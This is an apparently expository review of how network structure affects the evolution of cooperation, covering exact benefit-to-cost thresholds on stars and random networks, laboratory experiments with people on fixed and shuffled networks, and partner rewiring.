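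Two such walks start from agents i and j, and at each step a coin toss decides which one moves. The walks eventually meet at a common ancestor, and the expected time until they do is the coalescence time, τ. The coalescence times satisfy one linear equation for every pair of agents, and a computer can solve these equations quickly even for networks of hundreds of agents. The coalescence time also equals the expected time that i and j spend with different strategies after a single newcomer appears, so two agents with a short coalescence time usually have the same strategy.

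Now pick an agent with probability proportional to its degree and take n random steps from it. Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average coalescence times between the two ends of walks of one, two and three steps, and let T be the expected time until one strategy has taken over. Selection favours cooperation if

−cT + b(T − t₁) > −c(T − t₂) + b(T − t₃)

The left side describes a cooperator, who pays c throughout and receives b from a partner for as long as the partner also cooperates. The right side describes an agent two steps away, who pays c while it cooperates and whose own partners are three steps from the first cooperator. The two are compared because they are rivals under death-birth updating. When an agent revises its strategy, its neighbours compete to be copied, and those neighbours are two steps from one another.

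T cancels, which leaves b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂. If t₃ is larger than t₁, the threshold is

(b/c)* = t₂ / (t₃ − t₁)

The numerator reflects how often a cooperator gives up payoff while its rival does not, and the denominator reflects how much more often the cooperator has cooperating partners than its rival does.

Four agents in a row, numbered 1 to 4, are enough to show the calculation. Start walks from agents 1 and 2. If the walk at 1 moves, it can only go to 2, and the two meet. If the walk at 2 moves, it goes to 1 half the time and to 3 otherwise. Hence τ₁₂ = 1 + τ₁₃/4. The other pairs give similar equations, with these solutions:

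| Pair | Coalescence time |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2, or 3 and 4 | 15/7 ≈ 2.14 |
| 2 and 3 | 23/7 ≈ 3.29 |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 4 | 32/7 ≈ 4.57 |
| 1 and 4 | 39/7 ≈ 5.57 |

Averaging over walks gives t₁ = 2.52, t₂ = 1.52 and t₃ = 2.90. t₂ is the smallest because two-thirds of two-step walks return to where they began. The threshold is 1.52/(2.90 − 2.52) = 4, although the agents have only 1.5 partners on average. Of the six ways to connect four agents, the row is the only one on which selection can favour cooperation.

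### The star, and how to repair it

A star has one hub and any number of leaves, whose only partner is the hub. A random walk on it alternates between the hub and a leaf, so a walk of one or three steps has one end at the hub and the other at a leaf. All leaves are alike, so t₃ equals t₁ and the denominator is zero. No benefit is then large enough for selection to favour cooperation.

The reason is that a leaf that revises can only copy the hub, whatever the hub earned, so payoffs matter only when the hub revises and chooses which leaf to copy. All the leaves have just played the same hub, so they all received the benefit if it cooperated and nothing if it defected. The defecting leaves earned more than the cooperating ones because they avoided the cost of cooperating.

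Allen and colleagues found that small changes to the star can remove this obstacle. The thresholds below are for stars with very many leaves.

| Network | Threshold for b/c |
|---|---|
| Star | none |
| Star with its leaves linked in pairs | 8 |
| Star with its leaves linked in a ring | 7.7 |
| Two stars, a leaf of one linked to the hub of the other | 3 |
| Two stars, linked leaf to leaf | 2.8 |
| Two stars, linked hub to hub | 2.5 |
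| Many stars, all hubs linked to one another | 1.5 |

Two stars joined at their hubs have a threshold of 4 when each hub has one leaf, because the network is then a row of four agents. The threshold falls to 2.59 when each hub has 20 leaves.

Linking the hubs of two stars helps cooperation because whole stars can then compete. Suppose everyone in one star cooperates and everyone in the other defects. When the defecting hub revises its strategy, it compares the cooperating hub, which earns nearly b − c per game, with its own leaves, which earn nothing. When the cooperating hub revises, it compares its own leaves, which earn b − c each, with the defecting hub, which earns almost nothing. Both comparisons favour cooperation whenever b is greater than c. But cooperators must first take over a star, and defectors still have the advantage within a star, so the threshold for b/c stays well above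 1.

With m stars whose hubs are all linked, the threshold is (3m − 1)/(2m − 2). This is 2 for three stars and 1.6 for ten, and it approaches 1.5 as m grows. The average degree k is about 2, so the rule b/c > k can be too strict as well as too lenient when degrees are unequal.

### More than a million random networks

Allen and colleagues calculated thresholds for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 agents, built by ten methods. On 71% of them, selection favours cooperation if the benefit is large enough. All of these thresholds were above the network's average degree, so clusters of stars are an exception. On the other 29%, the formula gives a negative number, which means that no benefit is large enough. Selection can instead favour spite, which means harming others at a cost to oneself.

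Thresholds rose with average degree until cooperation became impossible, but they varied widely among networks with the same average degree. Even the full list of degrees does not determine the threshold, because some of the 112 ways to connect six agents have identical lists of degrees but different thresholds. Earlier work had proposed the average degree of an agent's neighbours as an approximation, but this also left much of the variation unexplained.

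### One strong tie

Strong ties between pairs of agents helped cooperation most. Suppose an agent picks a partner at random, in proportion to the strength of its ties, and the partner then picks one of its own partners in the same way. The threshold is low if the partner often picks the first agent back. On large networks where no agent is too dominant, the threshold is roughly 1 divided by a weighted average of the probability that this happens. When everyone has k equal ties, this probability is 1/k, so the threshold is roughly k, as in the simple rule.

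In a large network where each agent has ten equal ties, the threshold is 10. If the agents keep all ten ties but pair off, and each devotes half its interactions to the other member of its pair, the threshold falls to 3.6. If each devotes 90%, it falls to about 1.2. Pairing off can also make cooperation possible where everyone is linked to everyone else. In such a population of 100, cooperation becomes possible once each agent's tie to its partner is more than 12 times as strong as each of its other ties. When that tie is 100 times as strong, the threshold is 4.1.

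Small groups have a similar effect. If 100 agents form 20 groups of five, with extremely weak ties between groups, the threshold is about 4.3. If they form two groups of 50, it is about 2,400. Dividing a population therefore helps only if the groups are small.

Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, reduced this to a single number for networks in which all agents spend the same total time interacting. They first count each agent's partners, giving little weight to those it seldom meets. For example, an agent that spends half its time with one partner and splits the rest evenly among nine others counts as having 3.6 partners. They then take a weighted harmonic mean of these counts, in which small values have the most influence. The result, called the network's effective degree, replaces k in the formula for regular networks.

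Having a few agents with very many partners therefore does not necessarily raise the threshold much. In one 30-agent network grown by preferential attachment, with tie strengths adjusted to give every agent the same total interaction time, the average degree was 5.6 and the effective degree about 2.5. In a more extreme example, a large ring is weakly connected to an equally large group whose members are all linked to each other. As the population grows, the average degree increases without limit, but the effective degree approaches 4.

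Getting close to the ideal threshold of 1 can require ties of very unequal strength. Chowdhury (2026), in *The resource cost of cooperative invasion*, studied six agents in a row under birth-death updating, which never favours cooperation when all agents have the same total tie strength but can when ties are suitably unequal. For a threshold of 1.01, the strongest tie must be at least about 6.6 million times as strong as the weakest. At that minimum ratio, the outcome takes roughly 1,200 copying events to settle without selection.

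### Why hubs helped in the simulations

These results seem to conflict with the simulations of Santos and Pacheco, in which hubs helped cooperation spread to most of a scale-free network. One reason is that the exact formula averages payoffs over partners, which removes the advantage hubs get from having more partners. Allen and colleagues also give a version for summed payoffs, which lowers the threshold for the two joined stars with 20 leaves each from 2.59 to about 1.33. It doesn't change the result for the single star, because the competing leaves play only one game each.

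Averaging cannot be the whole explanation, because Ohtsuki and colleagues also summed payoffs, and cooperation on their scale-free networks still needed b/c to exceed the average degree. The strength of selection also differs. Santos and Pacheco's players never copied a neighbour who had earned less, whereas under weak selection a large total makes a hub only slightly more likely to be copied. Allen and colleagues' formula remained accurate in simulations where cooperating reduced fitness by up to 2.5%, but selection at that strength is still far from copying driven by payoffs alone.

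Santos and Pacheco started with half the players as cooperators and measured how many cooperated later, while the formula determines whether a single cooperator's chance of taking over exceeds 1/N. Cooperators may exceed a scale-free network's tipping point when they start as half the population but not when there is only one. Santos and Pacheco also used a milder prisoner's dilemma than the donation game.

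### What the threshold leaves out

McAvoy and Allen show that the network with the lowest threshold is not always the best for cooperation. They compare two irregular networks of 50 agents with summed payoffs. At b = 10 and c = 1, both favour cooperation, but the one with the higher threshold gives a lone cooperator the larger boost.

Selection boosts a lone cooperator's chance of taking over by an amount proportional to b(t₃ − t₁) − ct₂. The threshold is the value of b/c at which this expression is zero, so it does not show how steeply the expression rises above that point. On regular networks of the same size, t₂ is always N − 2, so the network with the lower threshold also gives the larger boost. This can fail when agents have different numbers of partners. The table compares the two joined stars with a regular network that also has 42 agents, each with four partners. It gives a lone cooperator's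 chance of taking over for c = 1, δ = 0.01 and averaged payoffs. Without selection, that chance would be 2.38%.

| Network | Threshold | Chance at b = 4 | Chance at b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two joined stars | 2.6 | 2.41% | 2.53% |
| Regular, four partners each | 4.7 | 2.31% | 2.92% |

The stars favour cooperation at a smaller benefit, but a large benefit increases cooperation less on them. Leaves keep copying their hub, so one strategy soon takes over, and payoffs have little time to influence which one.

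Cooperation can leave most agents worse off even when the threshold is low. McAvoy, Allen and Nowak (2019), in *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies*, studied a network in which a small core of agents was linked to everyone and many outer agents were linked only to the core. Each cooperator paid a fixed cost c and split a fixed benefit b among its partners. When each agent revising its strategy compared its total payoff with that of one random neighbour, the threshold fell towards zero as the outer group grew. Selection could therefore favour cooperation even when c was greater than b. If everyone cooperated, the core collected almost all the benefits, and each outer agent had a net loss close to c.

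### Games that change with play

The formula assumes that a cooperative act always produces the same benefit. In practice, partners who work well together may benefit more from further cooperation, while neglect makes a shared resource less productive. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to games that change in this way. After each round, partners who both cooperated move to a game with a higher benefit, b₁. Any other outcome puts them in a game with a lower benefit, b₂.

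When the two benefits differ by the cost, c, the threshold for b₁/c falls from 2.5 to 1.92 on two large joined stars, from 8 to 5.6 on the star with paired leaves, and from 9.92 to 6.84 on one scale-free network. On that scale-free network, benefits of 7c and 6c are therefore enough together, although neither would be enough if the game never changed. The threshold falls because the changing benefit especially rewards pairs of cooperators, and a cooperator has a cooperating partner more often than its rivals do.

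The same arrangement makes cooperation harder in the snowdrift game, where the best reply to a cooperator is to defect. On the star with paired leaves, the threshold rises from 1.13 to 1.52. It also rises in a game where two players share equally whatever their contributions produce. Rewarding mutual cooperation with a better game therefore does not always promote cooperation, even on a fixed network.

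Zhang and colleagues also found that randomly alternating the donation game with the snowdrift game makes the single star's threshold finite without an added link, however rarely the snowdrift game is played. In the snowdrift game, mutual defection is the worst outcome, which weakens the position of a defecting hub. They describe their treatment of changing games as approximate, but its predictions closely matched simulations on a scale-free network, with ten million runs for each fixation probability.

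## Experiments with people on fixed networks

Santos and Pacheco's simulations with hubs and the rule b/c > k both assume that agents copy partners who earn more. Experiments can test whether people do this, but the results of the two best-known ones seem to conflict. In 2012, a Spanish team found that people cooperated as little on a network with hubs as on a lattice. In 2014, an American team found that cooperation on fixed networks remained stable if the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeded the number of partners.

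### 1,229 students in Aragón

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 played a prisoner's dilemma on computers at 42 high schools in Aragón, Spain, on 20 December 2011. The researchers placed 625 students on a 25-by-25 lattice, where each had four partners. The other 604 played on a heterogeneous network, where each had 2 to 16 partners, with an average of about three.

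In each round, students chose between two colours, which stood for cooperation and defection, and the choice applied to all their partners. Two cooperators earned 7 units each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing. Dividing by 7 gives R = 1, T = 1.43 and S = P = 0, the mild dilemma that Santos and Pacheco had simulated. In their simulations, most players on scale-free networks cooperated at this value of T.

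The students' cooperation rates were nearly identical on the two networks throughout the experiment. About 60% cooperated at first, but cooperation soon fell to about 40% and then drifted down to around 30%. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (Realpe-Gómez, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2016) puts the final level on the lattice at about 35%.

The way earnings were displayed made this a weaker test of hubs. Students saw each partner's choice and earnings, but the program rescaled the earnings to the viewer's own number of partners. If a partner had earned 10 units from two games, a student with five partners saw 25. Students therefore could not see that hubs earned more in total, and in the simulations hubs lost most of their influence when players compared averages instead of totals.

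### Fixed partners first, shuffled partners second

After 51 rounds with fixed partners, the same students played 59 rounds in which the program gave them new positions each time. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, who repeated the experiment with language models, report how often the average student cooperated:

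| Network | Fixed partners | Shuffled partners |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8% | 29.2% |
| Heterogeneous network | 40.5% | 32.2% |

Cooperation averaged about eight points higher with fixed partners, but the order of the two parts could explain the whole difference. The fixed part came first, and its average includes the opening rounds, when cooperation was close to 60%. By the last rounds of that part, cooperation had fallen to around 30%. The shuffled part then started at a low level and averaged about the same 30%.

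Shuffling may still have had some effect. The number of students who almost never cooperated rose in the second part, and Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues suggest that some gave up on cooperation because they could no longer retaliate against a partner who defected. The experiment had no group that started with shuffled partners, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

The order matters less for comparing the two networks, since students on both played the parts in the same order. Students on the heterogeneous network cooperated slightly more, by 3.7 points with fixed partners and 3.0 points with shuffled ones. Because most of the gap remained when partners were shuffled, it probably reflects differences between the two groups of students more than how they were linked.

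### Moody conditional cooperation

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues checked whether students copied the choice that paid best. They could predict a student's next choice from the last choices of the student and the student's partners, but not from the largest difference in earnings the student could see between cooperating and defecting.

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, had found this pattern, known as moody conditional cooperation, in an earlier lattice experiment. People who cooperated in the last round are more likely to do so again if many of their partners cooperated too. People who defected mostly keep defecting, whatever their partners did. The table gives the chance that a student in Aragón cooperated in the next round, estimated from straight lines fitted to the data.

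| Network and last choice | No partner cooperated | All partners cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, cooperated | 46% | 58% |
| Lattice, defected | 35% | 20% |
| Heterogeneous, cooperated | 48% | 60% |
| Heterogeneous, defected | 31% | 28% |

On the lattice, defectors were less likely to start cooperating when their partners cooperated, which suggests that some were exploiting those partners. The figures are averages over students who behaved very differently, with a few cooperating in more than 70% of rounds and many in less than 20%. Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, count at least five experiments with the moody pattern, including one at a fair in Barcelona with participants aged 17 to 87.

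These probabilities are enough to reproduce the decline. If 60% of the students on the lattice cooperate and everyone has a typical mix of cooperating and defecting partners, 53% of the cooperators cooperate again and 26% of the others switch to cooperation, so 42% cooperate in the next round. Repeating the calculation gives 38% and then 37%, where it settles. The actual average was 36.8%. A close match is expected because the probabilities come from the same students, but the calculation doesn't use payoffs or who is linked to whom. Even if clustering gave cooperators 20 percentage points more cooperating partners than defectors had, the level would rise only to about 39%.

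### Why the network drops out

In the earlier models, clusters of cooperators grow because players copy neighbours who earn more. Moody conditional cooperators ignore earnings, so a cluster's high earnings do not lead its neighbours to cooperate, and a hub's income gives it no special influence.

Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, built this behaviour into a model with 10,000 players of three types. Some cooperated 80% of the time regardless of what others did, and some 20% of the time. The rest were moody. If x is the share of a moody player's partners who cooperated, the player cooperated again with probability 0.38 + 0.62x, or switched from defection to cooperation with probability 0.15 − 0.1x. (The first slope is much steeper than in the table above, which also includes people who hardly respond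 to their partners.)

Cooperation depended only on the mix of player types, so it reached the same level on a lattice, a random network and a scale-free network as in a well-mixed population. In one example with slightly different probabilities, 59% of players mostly defect, 5% mostly cooperate and 36% are moody, and cooperation in the model's equation settles at about 34%. The network affected how earnings were distributed and slightly changed how fast the population settled.

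This explains why structure has no effect as long as people follow the rule, but the model assumes the rule and doesn't explain it. Payoffs affect the model only through the measured probabilities, and Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues note that they have no theory connecting payoffs to those probabilities. If people responded differently in a game with a larger benefit, the model could not predict it.

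The effect of a network also depends on whether people respond to the share or the number of their partners who cooperate. *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* (2025) uses experimental data to calculate the expected cooperation in each case. If people respond to the share, cooperation should be about 35% on any network. If they respond to the number, it should rise from 33% when people have four partners on average to 40% when they have sixteen. In Aragón, cooperation did not vary significantly with a student's number of partners, which fits the first case better, although there were too few hubs for a precise test.

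Cimini and Sánchez asked how people might come to follow such a rule. In their simulations, players adjusted their moody behaviour by copying others, by best response or by reinforcement learning. Players using reinforcement learning ignored their partners' earnings and repeated choices that earned them at least as much as they hoped for. Only reinforcement learning led to stable moody behaviour and similar levels of cooperation on every network. Cooperation was around 30% when players hoped for a payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

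### Five networks and a shared pot

Clustering might still help conditional cooperators, because partners who also know one another can encourage each other to cooperate. Suri and Watts (2011) tested this idea in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* with groups of 24 people recruited online. Everyone had five partners, but the clustering coefficient ranged from 1, in a network of four separate groups of six, to 0.09, in a random network.

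Each player received 10 points per round and chose how many to contribute. Every contributed point returned 0.4 to the contributor and 0.4 to each partner, so the contributor lost 0.6 and the partners gained 2 in total. Contributions declined over the ten rounds in much the same way on all five networks, with no significant difference between them across 23 runs.

Suri and Watts then replaced four players with programs that always contributed everything or nothing. They spread these programs out so that nearly every person had exactly one as a partner. People contributed more when linked to a program that contributed everything and less when linked to one that contributed nothing, so they were conditional cooperators. But the effect was no larger on highly clustered networks. Links between two people made their contributions more similar, which raised contributions near the programs that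 gave everything and lowered contributions near those that gave nothing. Clustering reinforced both effects, and they cancelled out.

In a third series, Suri and Watts placed four generous programs in two adjacent pairs. The programs' partners contributed more than people without such a partner. The partners of those partners contributed slightly less than people in the same positions had in runs without programs, whereas they would have contributed more if cooperation were contagious. People with two generous programs as partners also contributed less than people with one, perhaps because so much generosity made free riding more tempting. Spreading cooperators out therefore reached more people than concentrating them.

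*Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013), by contrast, describes earlier laboratory evidence for contagion as clear. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as contagion. Suri and Watts found that people influenced their direct partners, but found no influence beyond them. An earlier claim that cooperation spreads across three steps came from an experiment that formed new groups every round. Suri and Watts point out that distance in that analysis partly measured how long a person's own behaviour lasted.

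### Rings with a larger benefit

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), Rand, Nowak and colleagues suspected that most earlier experiments had failed because the benefits were too small for the number of partners. They arranged people on rings and linked each person to one, two or three people on each side. Cooperating cost 10 points per partner and gave each partner 20, 40 or 60 points, so b/c was 2, 4 or 6. As in the Aragón experiment, each person made one choice that applied to all partners, and saw their partners' choices and earnings.

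In the first experiment, 109 students at Yale played in 13 sessions of about eight people. Each student had two partners, the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 6, and the game lasted 50 rounds. In the seven sessions with fixed positions, cooperation stayed high and showed no significant decline. In the six sessions with shuffled positions, cooperation fell and was significantly lower in the second half. Different people played the two versions, so the order of play cannot explain the result.

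The second experiment ran online with 1,163 people in 48 sessions averaging 24 players. It lasted 15 rounds and covered all nine combinations of the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) and the number of partners (k), plus shuffled versions of the three in which b/c exceeded k. In the second half of the game, cooperation held steady in those three combinations when positions were fixed. It kept falling in the shuffled versions and in the other six combinations, including those where b/c equaled k. A difference remained after Rand and colleagues controlled for b/c, so the benefit alone did not explain the pattern.

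Cooperators also formed clusters when b/c was above k. They had a larger share of cooperating partners than defectors did, and defectors did not earn significantly more than cooperators. In the other combinations of b/c and k, no such clusters formed and defectors earned more.

The simple rule assumes a large population. For a group of 24, the exact formula for regular networks requires b/c to exceed 2.2 with two partners, 5.5 with four and 11 with six. The same three combinations meet this condition, though the one with four partners does so only narrowly. In a group of 15, the size of the smallest session, four partners would require a ratio above 7.4.

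The experiment supports the threshold more strongly than it supports the theory behind it. When b/c exceeds k, one cooperating partner covers the cost of cooperating with everyone. People who cooperate whenever they do not lose by it would therefore produce a similar threshold without copying anyone, as Rand and colleagues acknowledge. In the simulations of *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, players who learn only from their own results also cooperate more on a fixed ring than on a shuffled one when b/c is 6, but not when it is 2. *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* argues that copying a successful partner makes little sense when that partner has different neighbours.

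### Whether the two experiments conflict

The table compares the experiments using the ratios that Rand and colleagues calculated. It includes a 2010 lattice experiment by Arne Traulsen and colleagues. Some games, including the one in Aragón, have no single benefit and cost, so the table gives an equivalent ratio from a more general formula, (P + S − R − T)/(R + S − P − T).

| Experiment | Ratio | Partners | Ratio above partners? | Cooperation |
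|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 3 | 4 | no | fell |
| Grujić and colleagues | 5.67 | 8 | no | fell |
| Suri and Watts | 2.67 | 5 | no | fell |
| Rand and colleagues, six combinations | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 | no | fell |
| Rand and colleagues, three combinations | 4 or 6 | 2 or 4 | yes | stable |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 5.67 | 4 | yes | fell |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, heterogeneous | 5.67 | 3.13 on average | yes | fell |

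(For Suri and Watts, the payoffs described above give a ratio of 3.3 with five partners, which is also too low.)

Most of the failures fit the rule, but those in Aragón do not. Rand and colleagues reply that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once and that high-school students may have experimented more. Running each network only once is a serious limitation because groups can differ for reasons unrelated to their network. Suri and Watts noticed that groups that started with higher contributions tended to keep contributing more than the others. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) reports lasting differences between groups in an experiment with 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages, though the experiment did not compare fixed networks.

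The data also support the second point. Clusters cannot last if people inside them keep switching to defection. In Rand and colleagues' online experiment, cooperators whose partners all cooperated switched to defection 5.1% of the time when b/c was above k, and 14.1% otherwise. On the lattice in Aragón, students in the same position switched about 42% of the time, according to the fitted line.

Besides age, a stronger incentive to defect may also help explain the result in Aragón. A cooperator surrounded by cooperators could earn 43% more there by defecting, compared with 20% or 33% in the three combinations where cooperation was stable. The general formula gives the Aragón game a high ratio partly because cooperating with a defector cost nothing, but that gives people surrounded by cooperators little reason to keep cooperating.

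*Interdependence between individual and social learning shapes cooperation with asymmetric exploration* (Hou, She and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for the different switching rates. Its simulated players sometimes try the opposite strategy for a while and keep it if it earns a higher payoff. After a short trial, defection usually looks better because partners have not yet reacted. After a long one, partners have begun to copy the new strategy, so cooperation can look better. Hou and colleagues contrast Traulsen's experiment with Rand's as if both satisfied b/c > k, but Traulsen's did not, because b/c was 3 and each person had four partners.

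The experiments therefore conflict over the general form of the threshold, but they also tested different things. Rand and colleagues provide the better evidence on whether fixed partners can help, because they ran many separate groups and assigned different people to the shuffled versions. But their rings had no hubs, so their results are not evidence for the earlier simulations of scale-free networks. The Aragón experiment included hubs and found no benefit from them, though the hubs' total earnings were hidden.

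All these experiments also required people to treat every partner the same way, so a player could punish a defector only by defecting against every cooperative partner as well. *Fast deliberation is related to unconditional behaviour in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma experiments* found that people tended to reciprocate when they played in pairs but defected unconditionally in network games.

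## When players can drop and choose partners

Outside the laboratory, people can often stop dealing with a defector and find someone else. Researchers call this dropping of one link and forming of another "rewiring". The network then changes along with the players' behaviour.

### Strategies and links that change together

Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, simulated 1,000 players who could change both their strategies and their partners. In each simulation, all players started with the same number of partners, from 10 to 40, and half of the players started as cooperators.

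Each step of the simulation updates either a strategy or a link. The ratio W is the average number of link updates per strategy update. The network never changes at W = 0, and four in five steps are link updates at W = 4.

In a strategy update, a random player A compares its total payoff, P_A, with the payoff P_B of a random partner B. It copies B's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(P_B − P_A))), where β = 0.005. Because β is so small, payoffs have only a modest influence, and A copies B 54% of the time even if B earned 30 more.

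In a link update, each player is satisfied if the other cooperates, so two cooperators keep their link. A cooperator linked to a defector tries to replace the link with one to a random choice of the defector's other partners. The defector wants to keep the link, so the outcome depends on their payoffs through the same formula. A cooperator who earned 30 less than the defector still succeeds in replacing the link 46% of the time. If both players defect, both want to leave, and the winner moves the link to one of the loser's partners.

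Choosing among a defector's partners requires no knowledge of strangers. It is also a reasonable choice because defectors look for cooperators too.

The hardest game Santos and colleagues tested was equivalent to a donation game with a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 2. With 30 partners per player, the rule b/c > k would require a ratio above 30, and defectors took over at W = 0. When W exceeded a critical value of about 4, cooperators eliminated defectors. This critical value was higher when players had more partners, because there were more links to change, and lower when payoffs had less influence.

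### How rewiring creates hubs

Under these rules, nobody drops a cooperator. When a cooperator leaves a defector, the cooperator keeps the same number of partners, the defector loses one and the new partner gains one. When two defectors separate, one of them loses a partner. A player's number of partners therefore cannot fall while it cooperates. Links move between players without changing in total, so some players come to have more partners than others even though everyone starts with the same number.

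The largest hubs appeared when W was near its critical value, because the few cooperators that survived there each attracted many links. When rewiring was slower, cooperators died out before they could gain many partners. Faster rewiring let more cooperators survive, so each attracted fewer links.

Hubs then help cooperation to spread, as they did in the simulations on scale-free networks, though Masuda's objection about participation costs applies here too.

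Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2010), in *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Dynamical Networks*, found an exact condition for a simpler model in which links change much faster than strategies. Each type of link has its own probability of breaking, and when a link breaks, one of its two players finds a new partner at random. The number of links of each type settles at a level proportional to the number expected by chance divided by that type's probability of breaking.

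In the donation game, this means that cooperators earn more than defectors if their share of the population, x, satisfies

x > c / ((b − c)(r − 1))

Here, a link between a cooperator and a defector is r times as likely to break as a link between two cooperators. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators must make up more than half the population for cooperation to spread if r = 2, but only more than a tenth if r = 6. If r is 1.5 or less, no share is large enough. Fast rewiring therefore gives the prisoner's dilemma a tipping point, like that of a stag hunt, and fewer cooperators are needed at the start when links break more selectively.

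### Fixed, shuffled, slow and fast

*Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) reports the best-known experiment on rewiring. Nearly 800 people, recruited online, played in groups of about 20. Cooperators gave up 50 points per partner and each partner gained 100, so b/c was 2. The computer created a fifth of all possible links at random, which gave people about four partners each. Under the rule b/c > k, the benefit was too small for cooperation to last on a fixed network. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing, so its expected length was five rounds.

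In two of the four versions, the computer picked some pairs of people at random after each round. One member of each pair learned what the other had just done and could cut the link between them or, if there was none, create one. The other person did not have to agree.

| Network | Changes after each round | Trend in cooperation | Cooperative choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | none | fell | 48% |
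| Shuffled | all links, at random | fell | – |
| Slowly updated | a choice for 10% of pairs | fell | 55% |
| Rapidly updated | a choice for 30% of pairs | stable | 62% |

The percentages are calculated from the numbers of choices that Jordan and colleagues later analysed for three of the versions. They average over early and late rounds, so they understate how much the networks differed by the end.

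People tended to break links with defectors and form links with cooperators. According to Harvard Gazette's *Nice guys can finish first* (2011), defectors were twice as likely to start cooperating after others shunned them, so exclusion seems to have worked as a sanction. Because the computer picked the pairs, chance partly determined which defectors lost links. This makes it more plausible that losing links caused the change.

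In *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating* (Wang, Suri and Watts, 2012), players in groups of 24 could choose whom to drop and whom to approach, and new links required both players' consent. Everyone could see what everyone else had done in up to five previous rounds. Cooperation stayed between 80% and 100% for most of the game, then collapsed as the twelfth and last round approached.

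One change of partner every three rounds was enough to raise cooperation significantly. In Rand and colleagues' slowly updated networks, people made about one linking decision per round, but cooperation still fell. Being able to choose which partner to drop or approach may therefore matter more than having many chances to change partners. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments also used different payoffs and gave players different information.

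### How partners influence each other

Jordan and colleagues used Rand and colleagues' data to study contagion, the tendency of people to adopt their partners' behaviour. They tested whether defectors were more likely to start cooperating when more of their partners cooperated, and whether cooperators were more likely to start defecting when more of their partners defected.

Cooperation and defection were both contagious on the fixed network, but defection was more so. The odds that a cooperator switched to defection were about ten times as high when all partners defected as when none did. The odds that a defector switched to cooperation were about twice as high when all partners cooperated as when none did.

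On the rapidly updated network, cooperation showed no clear contagion in the first four rounds, when people were forming many new links. It became contagious from the fifth round, once the network had settled. Jordan and colleagues suggest that defectors first switched to cooperation to attract new partners, whatever their current partners were doing. In support of this, people who had just gained more partners were less influenced by how their partners behaved. The early estimate was too imprecise to rule out contagion, but the data show that contagion grew stronger over time.

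Defection remained contagious throughout. Cooperators rarely had the chance to cut a link to a defector instead of defecting themselves. Even on the rapidly updated network, the computer picked only 30% of pairs per round and let one of the two people decide, so a player had a 15% chance of being able to cut any given link in a round. Players could defect in every round, and Jordan and colleagues suggest that they preferred to retaliate at once.

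### Changing behaviour or leaving defectors out

Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways that choosing partners can help cooperation. Defectors may start cooperating to keep or regain partners, or cooperators may link up with each other and exclude defectors.

Six cooperators and four defectors play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and at first everyone is linked to everyone else. The cooperators then drop the four defectors, who stay linked to one another. The last two rows show what happens if some or all of the defectors start cooperating and the cooperators take them back.

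| Situation | Cooperators | Links | Links with mutual cooperation | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked | 6 | 45 | 33% | 6 | 18 | 108 |
| Defectors excluded | 6 | 21 | 71% | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Two reform and return | 8 | 29 | 97% | 14 | 0 | 112 |
| All four reform and return | 10 | 45 | 100% | 18 | – | 180 |

Exclusion more than doubles the share of links with mutual cooperation, although no player changes strategy. It also splits the population into two groups with no contact. Each cooperator earns 4 more, but total earnings fall by almost half because cooperators no longer provide benefits to defectors.

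Exclusion works by making it profitable for a defector to start cooperating. Before the split, a defector who switched to cooperating would earn 9 instead of 18. After the split, it earns nothing as a defector but would earn 12 if it cooperated and the six cooperators took it back. If only one defector returns, total earnings are 84, still less than before the split. In this example, exclusion raises total earnings only if at least two of the four defectors return and cooperate.

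Rand and colleagues measured how many people cooperated. Cutting links cannot raise that number by itself, so the higher cooperation on their rapidly updated networks reflects differences in behaviour. But cutting links and changes in behaviour reinforce each other, because people who have cut their links to defectors have less reason to retaliate by defecting.

*Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation* (Melamed, Simpson and Harrell, 2017) used an earlier survey to classify 360 people as prosocial or egoistic, then formed groups of twelve that were all prosocial, all egoistic or half of each. Each group played one game with fixed partners and another in which people could drop one partner after each round and receive a random new one. People could cooperate with some partners and defect against others. They dropped defecting partners 41% of the time and cooperating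 partners 15%.

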